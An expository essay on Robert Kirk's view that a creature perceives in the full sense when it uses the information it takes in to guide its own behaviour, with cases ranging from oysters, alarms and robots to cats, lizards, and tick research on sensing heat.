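# Perception in the full sense: when information is for the system that holds it

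## Reacting, learning and perceiving

Perception is how a person or an animal finds out about its surroundings through its senses. But almost everything reacts to its surroundings in some way. Iron rusts in damp air, a thermostat switches the heating on, and a daisy closes at night. Philosophers have long tried to say what an animal that sees or hears does beyond reacting. In *Zombies and Consciousness* (2005), the British philosopher Robert Kirk holds that a creature perceives "in the full sense" when the information it picks up is for the creature itself, because the creature uses it to guide its own behaviour. A smoke alarm doesn't meet this condition, but Kirk thinks a cat does. It is harder to decide whether bees, newborn babies and robots meet it.

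John Locke, in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689), used perception to separate animals from everything he ranked below them. Some plants were called sensitive because they move briskly when touched, but Locke thought their resemblance to animals was superficial. He attributed their movement to "bare mechanism", like the beard of a wild oat turning when moisture gets into it or a rope shortening when wet, and thought none of these had any sensation. Yet he could not help thinking that oysters and cockles, which do much less than a sensitive plant, had "some small dull perception".

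Locke attributes perception to oysters but not to plants because, he says, perception happens only when the mind notices what has reached the body. Fire can burn a man's flesh with no more effect than it has on a log, unless the motion continues to the brain and produces a feeling of heat there. A man deep in thought may fail to hear a sound even though it strikes his ear as it normally would. So a working sense organ and a sufficient impulse are not enough for perception. But Locke also held that each of us learns what noticing is by reflecting on our own mind, and we cannot reflect on an oyster's mind in that way.

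Locke argued from the oyster's build. Because it cannot move towards good things or away from bad ones, it would gain nothing from seeing or hearing them at a distance. Keen senses might even be a nuisance to an animal that has to lie where chance has put it and take whatever water comes, warm or cold, clean or foul. To show that such dim perception is possible, he described a very old man who has lost his memory, sight, hearing and smell, and asked how far such a man stands above a cockle. The comparison shows that a human mind could sink very low, but not that an oyster perceives even that much. Locke offered his boundary between animals and the rest of nature only as a conjecture "by the by".

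Locke's remark about the motionless oyster holds up better than his conclusion. It ties the value of a sense to what the animal can do with it. Locke never made this a test of perception, but three centuries later Kirk did something close to that. Kirk also disagrees with Locke about shellfish. He readily grants conscious experience to some non-human animals but doubts that bivalves have it.

### Information without a user

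The oat-beard takes in information, as the oyster does, in the most common technical sense of the word. The twist of the beard depends on how damp the air is, so anyone who looks at it can learn something about the weather. In this sense, one event carries information about another when the two are correlated, that is, when the first makes the second more or less likely. In symbols, an effect E carries information about a cause C if P(C | E), the probability of C given E, differs from P(C), the probability of C on its own.

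Suppose smoke fills a kitchen on 100 evenings out of 10,000, and the smoke alarm sounds on 90 of them. It also sounds on 99 of the 9,900 clear evenings. The chance of smoke on any given evening is 1 in 100, but when the alarm sounds, the chance rises to 90 in 189, or nearly one half. The alarm therefore carries quite a lot of information about smoke, even though just over half of its soundings are false. An alarm that rang constantly would carry none, because it would ring whether or not there was smoke.

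Information of this kind is common. A footprint carries it, and so do sunburn and a wet pavement. One thing can carry information about another without either causing the other. A falling barometer carries information about a coming storm because a drop in air pressure lies behind both. Nobody has to use the information, either. A wet pavement is a sign of rain even if nobody sees it. So the cat and the alarm both take in information about their environment, and this cannot be what separates them. Kirk uses the phrase "mere reactivity" for cases like the alarm, litmus paper and camera film. Such things discriminate between different substances or conditions only in the sense that they behave differently when those things act on them.

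### Stimulus, response and conditioning

Kirk borrows many of psychologists' terms for the simpler ways in which animals react and learn. A *stimulus* is an event that acts on an organism and affects what it does, such as a puff of air against the eye. A *response* is what the organism does as a result, such as blinking. A *reflex* is an automatic link between a stimulus and a response, such as the narrowing of the pupil in bright light. Kirk points out that nothing in nature marks an event as a stimulus or a response, so how we apply these labels depends partly on what we want to explain. He mostly wants to explain how a creature's behaviour helps it to survive.

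In *classical conditioning* an old response comes to follow a new stimulus. A cat's mouth waters at the taste of fish. If the sound of the tin-opener regularly comes just before the fish, after a while the sound alone will make its mouth water. In *instrumental conditioning* the consequences of an act change how often the animal performs it. A dog scratches at the back door, somebody lets it out, and it scratches more readily the next time it wants to go out. The practical difference is whether the reward depends on what the animal does. The cat gets the fish however it responds to the tin-opener, but the dog gets out only if it scratches.

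Both are learning, in that experience leaves a lasting change in behaviour, but we can't tell from either term whether the animal perceives in the full sense. Kirk calls classical conditioning a very primitive kind of learning. He uses these terms without being a behaviourist, someone who thinks psychology should study only stimuli and responses and leave out inner processes. He refers to the many examples Charles Gallistel has collected of animal behaviour that behaviouristic psychology seems unable to explain.

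### From zombies to prawns

Kirk came to perception through the philosophical idea of zombies. A zombie in this sense is an imaginary being that is physically identical to a human and behaves like one, but has no conscious experience. If zombies are possible, the physical facts do not fix the facts about consciousness, and physicalism, the view that everything including the mind is physical, is false. The idea predates Kirk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zombies*, which Kirk wrote, traces it from Descartes's animal automata to G. F. Stout, who in 1931 described a world in which people build bridges and make speeches in parliament without having any experiences, and then to an "imitation man" in a 1970 work by Campbell. Kirk brought the zombie into the modern debate in two papers of 1974, and by his own account the idea turned him from a "hard-nosed physicalist" into a "zombie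 freak". Larry Hauser (2006), in his review *Zombies and Consciousness*, credits him with being the first to use the name.

Kirk later changed his mind. In his encyclopedia entry, he concedes that his 1974 arguments fell short because they rested on much the same intuitions as the idea they were supposed to support. According to *Robert Kirk*, the University of Nottingham's profile of its emeritus professor, his 2005 book "to some extent atones for his error". His main argument in the book is that the zombie story makes experiences into by-products with no physical effects, in which case people could not notice their experiences or think about them, as they plainly do. Hauser found this compelling, but Dmytro Sepetyi (2021) objects, among other things, that Kirk takes for granted that thinking is a physical process, which a believer in zombies can deny.

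Kirk develops his positive views in several books. *Raw Feeling* (1994) has a chapter on perceptual information, followed by one on what it is to be a conscious subject. In the 2005 book, he sets out the account of full perception in chapters six and seven, and in chapter eight defends it against the charge that it demands too much of animals. *The Conceptual Link from Physical to Mental* (2013) is mostly about physicalism. In her review *The Conceptual Link from Physical to Mental*, Ana K. Diaz (2014) explains that Kirk argues there that truths about minds redescribe the reality that physics describes. In *Robots, Zombies and Us* (2017), he again defended functionalism, roughly the view that something is a mental state because of the part it plays in the workings of the whole creature.

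Kirk's 2005 book opens with the case of a cook who was charged with cruelty to animals after putting live prawns on a hot plate, where they wriggled and writhed. The case collapsed because nobody could get expert advice on whether prawns feel pain. Kirk sees two sorts of ignorance here. Zoologists do not know everything about how a prawn's nervous system works, and more research would help with that. But even if they knew everything, and found that all the writhing was built-in reflexes, we would still need to know which of those facts bear on whether the prawn feels anything, and why. That second problem is philosophical, and Kirk wants an answer general enough to cover prawns, people, robots and any creatures on other planets.

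This is why Kirk starts from simple animals. He suspects that we are dazzled by the human ability to talk, think about ourselves and guess at one another's thoughts. Starting from human beings makes it easy to suppose that perceiving requires language or a rich stock of concepts. We can see how little it might require if we ask instead what we would have to add to an insect or a prawn to make it a plausible perceiver. Ordinary psychological words give some guidance, but we become less comfortable applying them as the animals get simpler. Most people will say that a chimpanzee works things out and that a cat has moods, but they hesitate over insects and shellfish and refuse altogether with bacteria. Physical likeness to us doesn't decide the matter, since we would soon be talking about the plans and intentions of large spider-like creatures if they climbed out of a spacecraft and started rounding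 up humans for study.

### Five types of system

To find out what must be added, Kirk describes a series of behaving systems, sorted by how their behaviour comes about. A behaving system is anything, living or built, whose behaviour we can explain by what goes on inside it and what acts on it.

| Type of system | How its behaviour comes about |
|---|---|
| Pure reflex system | Each stimulus on a fixed list causes its own built-in response. |
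| Pure reflex system with acquired stimuli | Experience can attach new stimuli to the built-in responses. |
| Triggered reflex system | Special conditions switch one set of reflexes on and another off. |
| Triggered reflex system with acquired conditions | Experience can change the conditions that switch a set on. |
| Decider | The system chooses between courses of action on the basis of its own information and goals. |

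Whether a creature belongs to one of the four reflex types depends on all of its behaviour. A person who blinks at a puff of air is still a decider, because deciders can have any number of reflexes as long as some of their behaviour comes from their own decisions. Kirk describes six linked capacities that deciding requires, and only systems that have them perceive in the full sense.

He calls the definitions "artificially schematic", and they are. Even single-celled organisms fit them badly. *Euglena*, a microscopic swimmer, moves towards weak light and away from strong light. One can describe this as two fixed reflexes, with the strength of the light as the stimulus and the direction of swimming as the response. But swimming towards a light looks more like a reflex in its own right than like a single response. On that description, the strength of the light switches one reflex on and another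 off, and the same organism belongs two rows further down the table.

Other systems fit no row of the table. Kirk excludes from the reflex types any system in which the output of one reflex sets off another, because such chains can in principle do whatever a programmed computer can. The dog at the back door is also hard to place, because instrumental conditioning changes what an animal does, and none of the reflex types can modify its responses in light of their results. Yet a mechanism that simply strengthened whatever act had come before a reward would not have to weigh one course of action against another, so it need not be a decider either. Kirk accepts that many systems are neither reflex systems nor deciders and that a great many cases are indeterminate. The types serve to mark contrasts, and the table is not meant for classifying every species.

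### Psychological words in a neutral sense

The last row of the table contains words such as "chooses" and "goals", and Kirk's fuller description of deciders adds that they interpret information and assess their situation. In everyday talk these words suggest a conscious mind, but if they meant that here, the account would assume consciousness before explaining anything. Kirk therefore asks for a neutral or purely functional reading, which lets us apply the words to a system without first establishing that it is conscious. To say that a bird interprets the gleam of two eyes behind the strawberry leaves is to say that what reaches its own eyes contributes to its grasp of the situation as one that includes a cat, and so to what it does next. This leaves open whether the bird has any experience of the eyes. Kirk's best support for this reading is that people themselves make decisions and classify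 things unconsciously, so the words can hardly require consciousness in every use.

The account of perception therefore does not depend on the argument about zombies. A philosopher who believes that zombies are possible can agree that they would be deciders and would perceive in Kirk's full sense, but still hold that they would feel nothing. Kirk thinks that conscious perception requires full perception and a further condition on how incoming information acts on the system.

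Maria Antonietta Perna, in her review *Zombies and Consciousness*, doubts that the words can be made as neutral as Kirk wants. He argues that we can judge whether a creature fits the description without first knowing whether it is conscious. Perna replies that this concerns how we apply a concept and leaves open how we formed it. Our idea of a creature that assesses its situation may come from conscious creatures, especially ourselves, and so may already include some idea of consciousness. She has a point, and it matters most where Kirk wants to prove that a system of a certain kind must be conscious, since the proof is circular if its premises already include consciousness. It matters less for the question of which systems perceive. There the risk is that "assesses" or "decides" will make a bee or a robot sound more like us than the evidence warrants, and the remedy is to say in each case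 which processes inside the system the word is meant to describe.

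## Information for the system itself

Kirk states his criterion on page 92 of *Zombies and Consciousness*, as an assumption he has already been relying on. He holds that to perceive in the full sense, a system must take in and keep information about its environment. The information must also be *for* the system, "because it uses it in initiating, monitoring, or controlling its own behaviour". Two chapters later he shortens this condition to "information which is for it, which it can use".

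To take in information, a system needs some inner state that changes with its surroundings. Kirk doesn't think of perceptual information as a list of facts. When a cat watches a mouse run, its eyes and nerves change in ways that help it follow the mouse, but it doesn't register that both pairs of legs are alternately stretched out and drawn together. The cat doesn't need words for what it picks up, and we may have no words for exactly what that is. In *De-sophisticating the Framework* (2005), the eighth chapter of his book, Kirk argues that we have no good reason to tie information and concepts so closely to language that only speakers could use what they take in.

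Retaining information can mean keeping it for only a few seconds. Kirk discusses the philosopher Earl Conee's objection that people with severe memory loss, such as some Alzheimer's patients, still see and hear. Kirk replies that a patient who can pick up a teacup must retain some information, or she could not tell whether her hand was on its way to the cup. He thinks it is an open question whether a patient who cannot behave coherently at all still perceives things or only reacts to them.

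Whether information is for the system depends mostly on how the system uses it. A cat initiates a chase when it sets off after a mouse, monitors the chase when it notices that it is falling behind, and controls the chase when it cuts the corner to catch up. Kirk joins these three words with "or" in his definition, but earlier in the chapter he says that full perception requires a system to monitor *and* control its behaviour. On the page after the definition, he moves from "initiate or monitor or control" to the claim that the system must be able both to initiate and to control what it does. That doesn't follow from the wording alone, since something might keep track of its own movements without being able to change them. Kirk argues that these abilities tend to come together, because a creature can't steer its behaviour unless it can tell what difference the behaviour is making. The "or"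 makes best sense if it applies to single pieces of information. One sight may only start an action and another may only correct it, but the creature must be capable of both.

Kirk also shifts between information that a system uses and information that it can use. The second, weaker condition is better. A cat that sees a bird on a high roof and goes back to sleep hasn't used what it saw, but it could have, and it may look for the bird there later.

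### From learning to control

Kirk's argument for the criterion begins with a modest claim about perception and has five steps:

1. Whatever else perceiving involves, it involves learning about one's environment.
2. Learning of this kind changes an individual so that it can deal with its surroundings in ways it otherwise could not, and the change lasts for at least a short time.
3. The environment also causes useful changes in us that are not perception, such as sweating.
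4. So a useful change with an outside cause is not enough for perception.
5. What sets perception apart is that it enables the individual to control its own behaviour.

"Learning" here covers more than conditioning. A cat that sees a mouse beside the shed has learnt where the mouse is, even if none of its habits change. It can now pounce in the right direction, which it could have done before only by luck.

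Sweating is a good test because it has so much in common with perception. It protects us from overheating, and it depends on information, since the nerve signals that trigger it vary with the heat. But sweating is automatic, and we can't decide to do it, though Kirk makes an exception for yogis. Suppose a man is sweating in a hot room. He also feels the heat, and he may open the window or leave it shut because the street is noisy. The same heat makes him sweat and gives him a reason to open the window, but he uses the information only when he decides what to do about the window. So the boundary Kirk is looking for can fall within a single person, not only between species.

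The last step is the weakest, because sweating shows that usefulness is not enough for perception but doesn't show that control is what is missing. Someone could instead say that the signals behind sweating don't represent anything in the outside world, or that they represent it in the wrong way. Kirk concludes that control is what is missing by asking what perception does for an animal and then checking the answer against cases. His argument therefore depends on how well his answer fits those cases and how it compares with rival answers.

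Kirk also changed his mind about what the argument establishes. He used to think there was a "fairly simple answer", that changes are perception if and only if they enable an individual to control its behaviour. But if a fly is a bundle of reflexes, it doesn't control its behaviour, so on that view it sees nothing, which is odd given its large eyes. Kirk now distinguishes grades of perception and doesn't object to saying that flies see. In the lower grades, information gets into an animal and affects what it does, but the animal as a whole doesn't monitor or control the result.

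This is an improvement, but it makes the criterion harder to refute. If someone insists that flies perceive, Kirk can reply that they do, but not "in the full sense", and that phrase may begin to look like a label for whatever he has chosen to pick out. The dispute is still about more than words, because Kirk makes full perception a condition of conscious perception. A mistake about what counts as full perception would therefore be a mistake about which animals might have experiences.

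Kirk kept the same overall plan in his later work. *Robots, Zombies and Us* (2017) has a chapter on "the basic package", his name for the six linked capacities of a decider, followed by one on what is needed beyond them.

### Pianos, cameras, alarms and robots

A piano meets almost none of the conditions. If you strike middle C, a listener can tell from the tone which key you struck, so the tone carries information in the sense of a correlation. But the piano retains nothing once the string stops sounding, and it doesn't learn from being played. Kirk uses the piano as a baseline. He says that a tick may be a simple reflex system and that, if so, it gathers no more information for its own use than a piano does.

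A camera comes closer to perceiving because it has a memory. Kirk is thinking of photographic film, which light alters permanently, so that the film later imposes a pattern on any light shining through it. The film keeps information about a scene, perhaps for a century, and the information even affects how the film behaves. Yet the camera perceives nothing, because it acquires information for its owners and not for itself. So acquiring and retaining information are not enough for perception, even when the information has effects.

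A smoke alarm is a harder case for the word "initiating", because the information that there is smoke starts the alarm's only behaviour, yet the alarm doesn't use that information. According to Kirk, this is because the alarm merely registers certain chemicals while they are affecting it, and otherwise registers nothing. It can't connect the smoke with anything else. A person who smells smoke may leave the house, look for the source or remember that a neighbour is burning leaves. The alarm has no alternatives, so the information can't help it choose between them. The smoke starts the noise, and the alarm does nothing further that we could call initiating it.

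Kirk describes a computer-controlled robot that paints cars and keeps a record of how much paint is left in its container. The engineers can use this record, which makes it information for them. The record is held in the robot's memory and may change what the robot does next, but Kirk doesn't think this is enough to make it information for the robot. The robot must also be able to assess its situation and decide what to do in light of the reading.

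Two such robots could use the record of their paint level differently. One stops and lights a lamp whenever the record falls below two litres. The other, with a half-painted door in front of it and a bonnet waiting, finishes the door because a join in the paint would show, then goes for more paint before starting on the bonnet. The second robot combines the paint level with other information and with a goal. But an engineer might have written a separate rule for just this situation, in which case the information would be no more for the second robot than for the first. To tell, we would have to find out how it arrived at its behaviour. Kirk thinks that robots of this kind are not normally deciders, but he leaves open that an unusually clever one could be. He objects to how ordinary robots work, not to their being made of metal.

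### Information for a part

Vertebrates also contain information that is not for them. Organs in the inner ear detect movements of the head, and signals from the feet and joints help the body keep its balance. Kirk gives the example of pressure on regions of the feet. A cat walking along a fence constantly corrects its posture in response to such signals, but this information is normally for a subsystem and not for the cat. It affects how the whole body moves without contributing to the cat's assessment of its situation. Information about a mouse on the other side of the fence, by contrast, can help the cat decide whether to jump down.

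Information that is normally for a part of an animal can sometimes be for the animal itself. A passenger standing on the deck of a ship may notice the pressure shifting from one foot to the other and sit down before she falls. That information had been keeping her upright without her attention, and now she can act on it. So whether information is for the animal or for a part of it depends on what it contributes to on a given occasion, not on which organ it comes from.

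The distinction between a whole and its parts depends partly on how we look at things. We usually count the digestive system as part of a person, but a physiologist may study it as a system in its own right. Kirk quotes a description of the gut wall as a "gut brain" with highly developed powers of decision. He thinks a gut that fits this description could be just a reflex system whose responses depend on conditions, though he doesn't rule out that it decides things. The flexibility in what counts as a system doesn't trouble him, because his account only requires that we can tell a system from its components once we have picked it out.

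Kirk puts a more serious objection as a choice between three answers. If information is for the whole animal whenever it reaches *some* of its subsystems, bees easily qualify. If it has to reach *all* of them, nobody qualifies, because what you see doesn't reach every subsystem in your body. If it has to reach a central controller, nobody qualifies either, since evolved brains don't seem to contain one. Kirk rejects the assumption behind all three answers, that whether information is for the whole animal depends on where it goes. He thinks it depends on whether the information guides the whole animal's behaviour through interpretation, assessment and decision, with these activities linked in the right way, which he calls integration. This avoids the objection, but it also means that a map of the brain's wiring would not show whether information is for the whole animal without some account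 of what the processes along the wires amount to.

### A predator overhead

The same signal can occur in very different systems. Suppose a farmer sets up a sensor above a hen run, and a horn sounds whenever a large dark shape crosses the sky. Nearby live a small lizard that has only reflexes and a young cat that a hawk could carry off. Each of the three has an inner state that a hawk usually causes. Suppose also that when this state occurs, the probability of a hawk overhead is 0.9 in all three cases, compared with perhaps 0.01 at an ordinary moment. The three then have the same information, as far as correlation goes.

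In the alarm, the signal closes a switch and the horn sounds, and the alarm can do nothing else with the information. If the farmer hears the horn, he can run out and wave his arms, so the information is for him.

In one of Kirk's examples, the sight of lettuce ordinarily makes the lizard move towards it. The pattern of light that a hawk produces switches off the lizard's food-getting reflexes and switches on its take-cover reflexes, so that the sight of undergrowth or a how now makes it run into it. Kirk grants that the hawk's presence is "registered" inside the lizard and that this is a primitive kind of memory. The lizard therefore does better than the alarm, since the signal is about its own danger, and it retains the signal for a while, which changes how it reacts to holes. Yet Kirk denies that the lizard uses the information, because the sight of a hole simply causes running when the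 take-cover reflexes are on, and the lizard never chooses between courses of action.

Suppose the cat is creeping up on a mouse when it sees the hawk. It may flatten itself against the ground, run for the shed, or carry on after the mouse because the hawk is still far away. If the hawk turns to cut it off from the shed, the cat can swerve towards the hedge. The information about the hawk combines with information about the mouse, the shed and the distance to each, and with what the cat wants. The cat also keeps track of whether its escape is working, which is the monitoring in Kirk's definition.

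If someone stretches wire netting across the yard, the horn still sounds and the lizard still runs, since its reflexes are fixed. A cat that has seen a hawk hit the netting and fly off might stay where it is, but still take cover in the open field. This would be some evidence, though not proof, that the cat is using the information. A reflex animal might also stop running when there is netting overhead, if experience could change what triggers its reflexes. Kirk admits that cats and dogs could conceivably turn out to be complex reflex systems, though he doubts it. If he is right about the cat, the example shows what using information consists in.

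### Two other dividing lines

Other philosophers also distinguish carrying information from perceiving or representing something, but they explain the difference in other ways. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Fred Dretske begins with indicators, inner states that occur when some outside condition holds. On his account, an indicator becomes a representation when learning gives it a role in causing behaviour because of what it indicates.

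A rat, for example, might have a brain cell that fires whenever a lamp is on. Pressing a lever produces food, but only while the lamp is lit. At first the rat presses the lever at random. Only the presses made while the cell is firing produce food, so the firing gradually becomes a cause of pressing. It acquires this role because it coincides with the light. If a fault later makes the cell fire in the dark, the rat will press the lever and get no food. The firing is then an error in a clear sense, since learning gave the cell the function of indicating that the lamp is on.

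In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), Tyler Burge, another American philosopher, distinguishes perception from mere sensory registration by *perceptual constancy*, the capacity to pick out the same thing or property while the stimulation of the senses changes. When a door swings open, the shape it projects into your eye changes from a rectangle to a narrow trapezium, but you still see a rectangular door. Coal in sunshine can send more light to the eye than white paper in a dim room, but the coal still looks black and the paper white. A cell that only responds to the amount of light falling on it has no constancy, so it would react more strongly to the coal than to the paper.

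The three criteria give the same result for the smoke alarm but different results for other cases. The table shows the results of each criterion alone, without anything else its author might add.

| Case | Kirk: use by the whole system | Dretske: an indicator recruited by learning | Burge: perceptual constancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A smoke alarm | No | No | No |
| A reflex animal born with the ability to pick out hawks at any distance and in any light | Only in a low grade | No | Yes |
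| A simple animal in which rewards give a light-sensitive cell a part in causing a movement, with no weighing of alternatives | Only in a low grade | Yes | No |
| A person who finds a stove in the dark by the warmth on her face | Yes | Yes, if she has learnt to do so | Not through the warmth alone |

Kirk and Dretske differ most clearly over the simple animal with the light-sensitive cell. Rewards have changed the animal's behaviour because the cell indicated something useful. That is what matters for Dretske's purposes, but for Kirk it leaves out the animal itself, which doesn't assess anything or choose between movements.

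They also disagree in the other direction, about creatures with no past. Kirk discusses a later book by Dretske, from 1995, in which experience depends on evolution having given the senses the job of providing information. The test case is Swampman, an exact duplicate of the philosopher Donald Davidson that comes into being by chance when lightning strikes a log in a bog. Swampman has no ancestors and has learnt nothing. On Dretske's view he has no experiences at all, even as he wades to the bank. Kirk regards this as a reason to reject the view. He allows that Swampman can't yet think that there is a lot of water about, since he has had no dealings with water from which to get the concept. But Kirk says that Swampman sees the water, because he takes in information and guides himself by it.

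Kirk and Dretske disagree over whether perception depends on what a state does now or on how it came to do it. Kirk's view seems better at explaining whether information is for the creature. Whether Swampman can avoid the next tree depends on how he is organised, and a different past would not help him if his organisation were the same. But Dretske's appeal to history gives him a clear account of error, which any theory of perception needs. Kirk's account is less tidy. He expects a decider to be able to notice, however dimly, when things don't fit its expectations, as when a cat waits outside a hole and the mouse comes out somewhere else. He doesn't think that any single relation makes information *about* a mouse. If a cat pounces on the mouse it has been stalking, the information that helped to guide the pounce was about that mouse. This works when the cat catches its prey, but it is less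 clear what the information was about when the cat pounces on a leaf.

Kirk's discussion of the same cat shows why he disagrees with the constancy criterion. To chase a mouse, the cat has to group a rapidly changing series of light patterns as belonging to one animal, and it should connect the squeaks with that animal too. This is close to what Burge requires. Kirk agrees that the cat needs this ability and calls it a precursor of having concepts, but he denies that only deciders have it. A reflex animal could do the same if it had a sufficiently complex front end, his term for the part of a system that detects and filters stimuli before they cause a response. Even if the front end uses a complex process to identify a hawk, the animal's response may still be a fixed reaction.

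One practical advantage of constancy is that an experimenter can test for it by keeping an object the same, varying the light or the distance, and seeing whether the animal still treats it as the same object. Constancy also plausibly explains how the senses can inform us about things in the world rather than the stimulation of our own skin and eyes, which Kirk says little about. But it doesn't establish whom the information is for. The woman looking for the stove feels more warmth on her face as she gets closer and less as she moves away, and a nearer but cooler stove would feel much the same. So there may be no constancy in what she feels. She can still decide to follow the warmth, stop when it gets too strong, and remember where the stove was. That is enough by Kirk's standard, and it would be strange to deny that the information is for her.

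### Do "use" and "control" define each other?

A critic might object that Kirk's definition is circular. Information is for a system if the system can use it, and a system can use information if it can guide its own behaviour on the basis of that information. But when Kirk lists the capacities of a decider, he describes control as guiding behaviour on the basis of information that the system can use, so the definition doesn't explain "use" to anyone who doesn't already understand it.

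The account is circular, but that would defeat it only if Kirk were trying to define psychological words in terms a physicist could accept, and he denies that his position requires this. In *The connection from physical to mental* (2013), Kirk points out that physics uses a very restricted set of concepts. A full physical description of a cat would leave nothing out, though it would not contain the word "use". Many ordinary words have to be explained together. Nobody can explain buying without mentioning selling, for example, but we can still tell a sale from a theft by finding out who agreed to what.

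Something similar works for the cat and the lizard, up to a point. We can ask whether the same signal leads to different actions when other information changes, whether the animal detects the effects of what it has done, and whether it changes course when it isn't getting closer to its goal. We can ask all this without using the words "use" or "control". But these questions don't amount to a definition, because simple devices can pass some of them in a minimal way. A thermostat, for example, responds to the effects of its own heating. Nor does a system have control just because a central mechanism affects its behaviour. Kirk imagines a creature with a fixed list of stimuli and a fixed list of responses, which a central randomiser pairs up each time. The creature doesn't control any of its behaviour, even though the randomiser affects all of it.

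The criticism has more force against the word "own". Kirk says that a decider must have its own information, make its own assessment and control its own behaviour. He describes the links that make these activities the system's own more by examples than by rules, and he doubts that anyone could turn them into a "crisp definition". This hardly matters for a thermostat or a healthy adult, because any reasonable reading gives the same answer. But two zoologists could agree on every question about what a bee's signals do and still disagree about whether the bee itself was using them.

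## Fixed reflexes: the tick

In Kirk's simplest type of system, the pure reflex system, a list of stimuli and their built-in responses covers everything the creature does: S0 causes R0, S1 causes R1, and so on to Sn causes Rn. Nothing that happens to the creature changes the list. The response therefore depends only on the present stimulus, which we can write as R = f(S). To predict what the creature will do next, we need to know what is acting on it now, but not how hungry it is or what happened to it yesterday.

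Kirk gives two entries for such a list, both from the fly. When a fly's feet lose contact with a surface, its wings start to buzz, and when its feet touch a surface, the buzzing stops. Both reactions make sense, since a fly in mid-air needs to fly and a fly on a surface may be standing on food. But the fly doesn't have to know this, because evolution has favoured flies with this wiring.

Such an animal's responses are connected, because one response often takes it to a place where it meets the next stimulus. When the fly lands, its feet touch a surface, which stops its wings. If there is sugar on the surface, sugar molecules reach receptors that set the mouthparts working. Kirk thinks an animal can lead a coherent, if limited, life in this way as long as its environment stays much the same. The order in its behaviour comes from the list and from how the world is arranged, so the animal doesn't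 need a plan.

These are not the chains of reflexes that Kirk excludes, because each reflex leads to the next through the outside world. This difference is real but not perfectly sharp, since an ant that follows a scent trail it laid earlier is also reacting to its own output. A creature that could leave enough different marks, and react to them, might do quite complicated things with a fixed list of reflexes.

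### Von Uexküll's tick

The best-known example of such a life is the tick that the biologist Jakob von Uexküll described in 1934. After mating, a female tick needs a meal of mammal's blood to produce her eggs. Von Uexküll thought a few cues were enough to lead her to one, including butyric acid, a smelly substance that mammals' skin glands give off.

| Stimulus | Response | What usually happens next |
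|---|---|---|
| Light on the skin | Climbing to the tip of a twig | A mammal passes underneath |
| Smell of butyric acid | Letting go and dropping | The tick lands in fur |
| Touch of hair | Running about | The tick reaches a bare patch |
| Warm, bare skin | Boring in and drinking | The tick fills with blood |

If the tick lands on something cold, it has missed the mammal and has to climb again. It can seem persistent without remembering that it failed, because once it is back on the ground with light falling on its skin, the first entry on the list applies again.

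Von Uexküll asked whether the tick was a machine or the operator of a machine, and answered that every animal is an operator, a subject with a world of its own. On that view, the smell of butyric acid would be information for the tick. But he described a narrow filter followed by fixed responses, and didn't identify anything else that the operator does.

Later research supports some of his details. According to a 2023 review, *Current Knowledge on Chemosensory-Related Candidate Molecules Potentially Involved in Tick Olfaction*, butyric acid attracts the black-legged tick, a North American relative of the tick he described. But it is only one of many smells that matter. The review also reports that several substances in breath attract two other American species, the lone star tick and the American dog tick, and that carbon dioxide attracts the most ticks. In another 2023 study, *Synergistic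 attraction of Western black-legged ticks, Ixodes pacificus, to CO2*, smells from microbes that live on deer skin attracted ticks when combined with carbon dioxide.

The neuroscientist Carola Städele doubts that carbon dioxide attracts ticks. In The Transmitter's interview *The secret sensory world of ticks*, she says that the ticks she exposed to the gas sat and waved their forelegs instead of walking or climbing. She concludes that the gas rouses ticks to look for other cues. Both findings could be right, since lone star ticks often walk after a host, while many other ticks wait for one to pass.

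Von Uexküll was wrong about some other points. Ticks do not usually drop on to their hosts. Wageningen University & Research's *Three secret weapons make tick persistent survivor* describes how they climb a blade of grass or a twig, wave their front legs, and try to latch on to a passing animal, which biologists call questing. Von Uexküll also thought that ticks had no sense of taste, because they would drink any liquid of the right temperature through a membrane, but Städele says that they have taste receptors. These corrections change the list of stimuli and responses, but they don't show that the tick does anything such a list couldn't describe.

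### Finding a host by its heat

A tick's main sensory equipment is Haller's organ, a group of sensory hairs near the tip of each foreleg. Some of the hairs sit in an open pit and others in a capsule, a tiny round chamber with a small opening in its cover. According to a description Kirk quotes, the organ detects temperature, humidity, carbon dioxide, ammonia, other chemicals and vibrations in the air. Städele thinks the evidence for smell is strong but suspects that the organ doesn't have many of the other functions people have attributed to it.

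Sensitivity to heat has the best experimental support among these other functions. In *Ticks home in on body heat* (2019), Carr and Salgado, who worked for the chemical company BASF, tested whether the capsule detects the heat radiation of a distant animal. The small opening would hinder smells from getting in, but it would also limit the directions from which heat could arrive, so the tick could tell where the heat was coming from.

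Researchers built a box one metre long with a metal plate, ten centimetres square, at each end. They left one plate at room temperature, heated the other, released ticks in the middle and gave them five minutes to move. With the heated plate at 37 °C, 40 of 48 female lone star ticks ended up within ten centimetres of it, one ended up near the unheated plate and seven were in between. At 30 °C, the ticks showed no clear preference.

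Further trials helped rule out other explanations. When Carr and Salgado covered the plates with aluminium foil, which gives off almost no heat radiation, the ticks lost their preference for the warm one. A plastic film that blocked air currents but let radiation through made no significant difference. When the researchers sealed the openings of the capsules with wax, the ticks no longer favoured the warm plate. Heat also affected where the ticks went but did not consistently change how fast they walked, as expected if heat steers ticks that are already searching.

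To test the range, Carr and Salgado placed 88 females at the far end of the box. In the first ten seconds, 45 of the ticks set off towards the opposite plate when both plates were at room temperature, and 76 did when the opposite plate was at 40 °C. Carr and Salgado infer that a tick could detect an adult at up to four metres, because a human torso is about four times as wide as the plate and so fills the same angle at four times the distance. This extrapolation assumes ideal conditions, and they tested no tick beyond one metre. The range for a clothed person might well be shorter, because a plate at 30 °C had no clear effect.

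Other ticks may use heat differently. Otálora-Luna, Dickens and colleagues (2022), in *Behavior of Nymphs and Adults of the Black-Legged Tick Ixodes scapularis*, let ticks climb a T-shaped wire with a plate at 32 °C near one arm and an unheated plate near the other. They tested lone star ticks and black-legged ticks, using 30 females, 30 males and 30 nymphs (young ticks) of each species. The warm plate attracted only the lone star ticks. In a second test, females of both species turned towards a hot lamp five centimetres away. Findings about one tick species may therefore not hold for another, and von Uexküll's account of "the" tick was too general.

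*A Field Study Examining the Attraction of Adult Dermacentor variabilis to Heat* (Stewart, Stahlman and colleagues, 2025) shows how heat might mislead a tick. The researchers released 298 dog ticks 7.5 metres from the edge of a road at two sites in Pennsylvania. They had removed Haller's organ from some ticks by cutting off the tips of their forelegs, and had painted over the eyes of others. They marked the ticks with fluorescent paint and tracked them at night with ultraviolet torches. The road surface was about 10 °C warmer than the ground around it, and intact ticks tended to move towards it. Ticks without Haller's organ stayed an average of about 0.9 metres further from the road than intact ticks.

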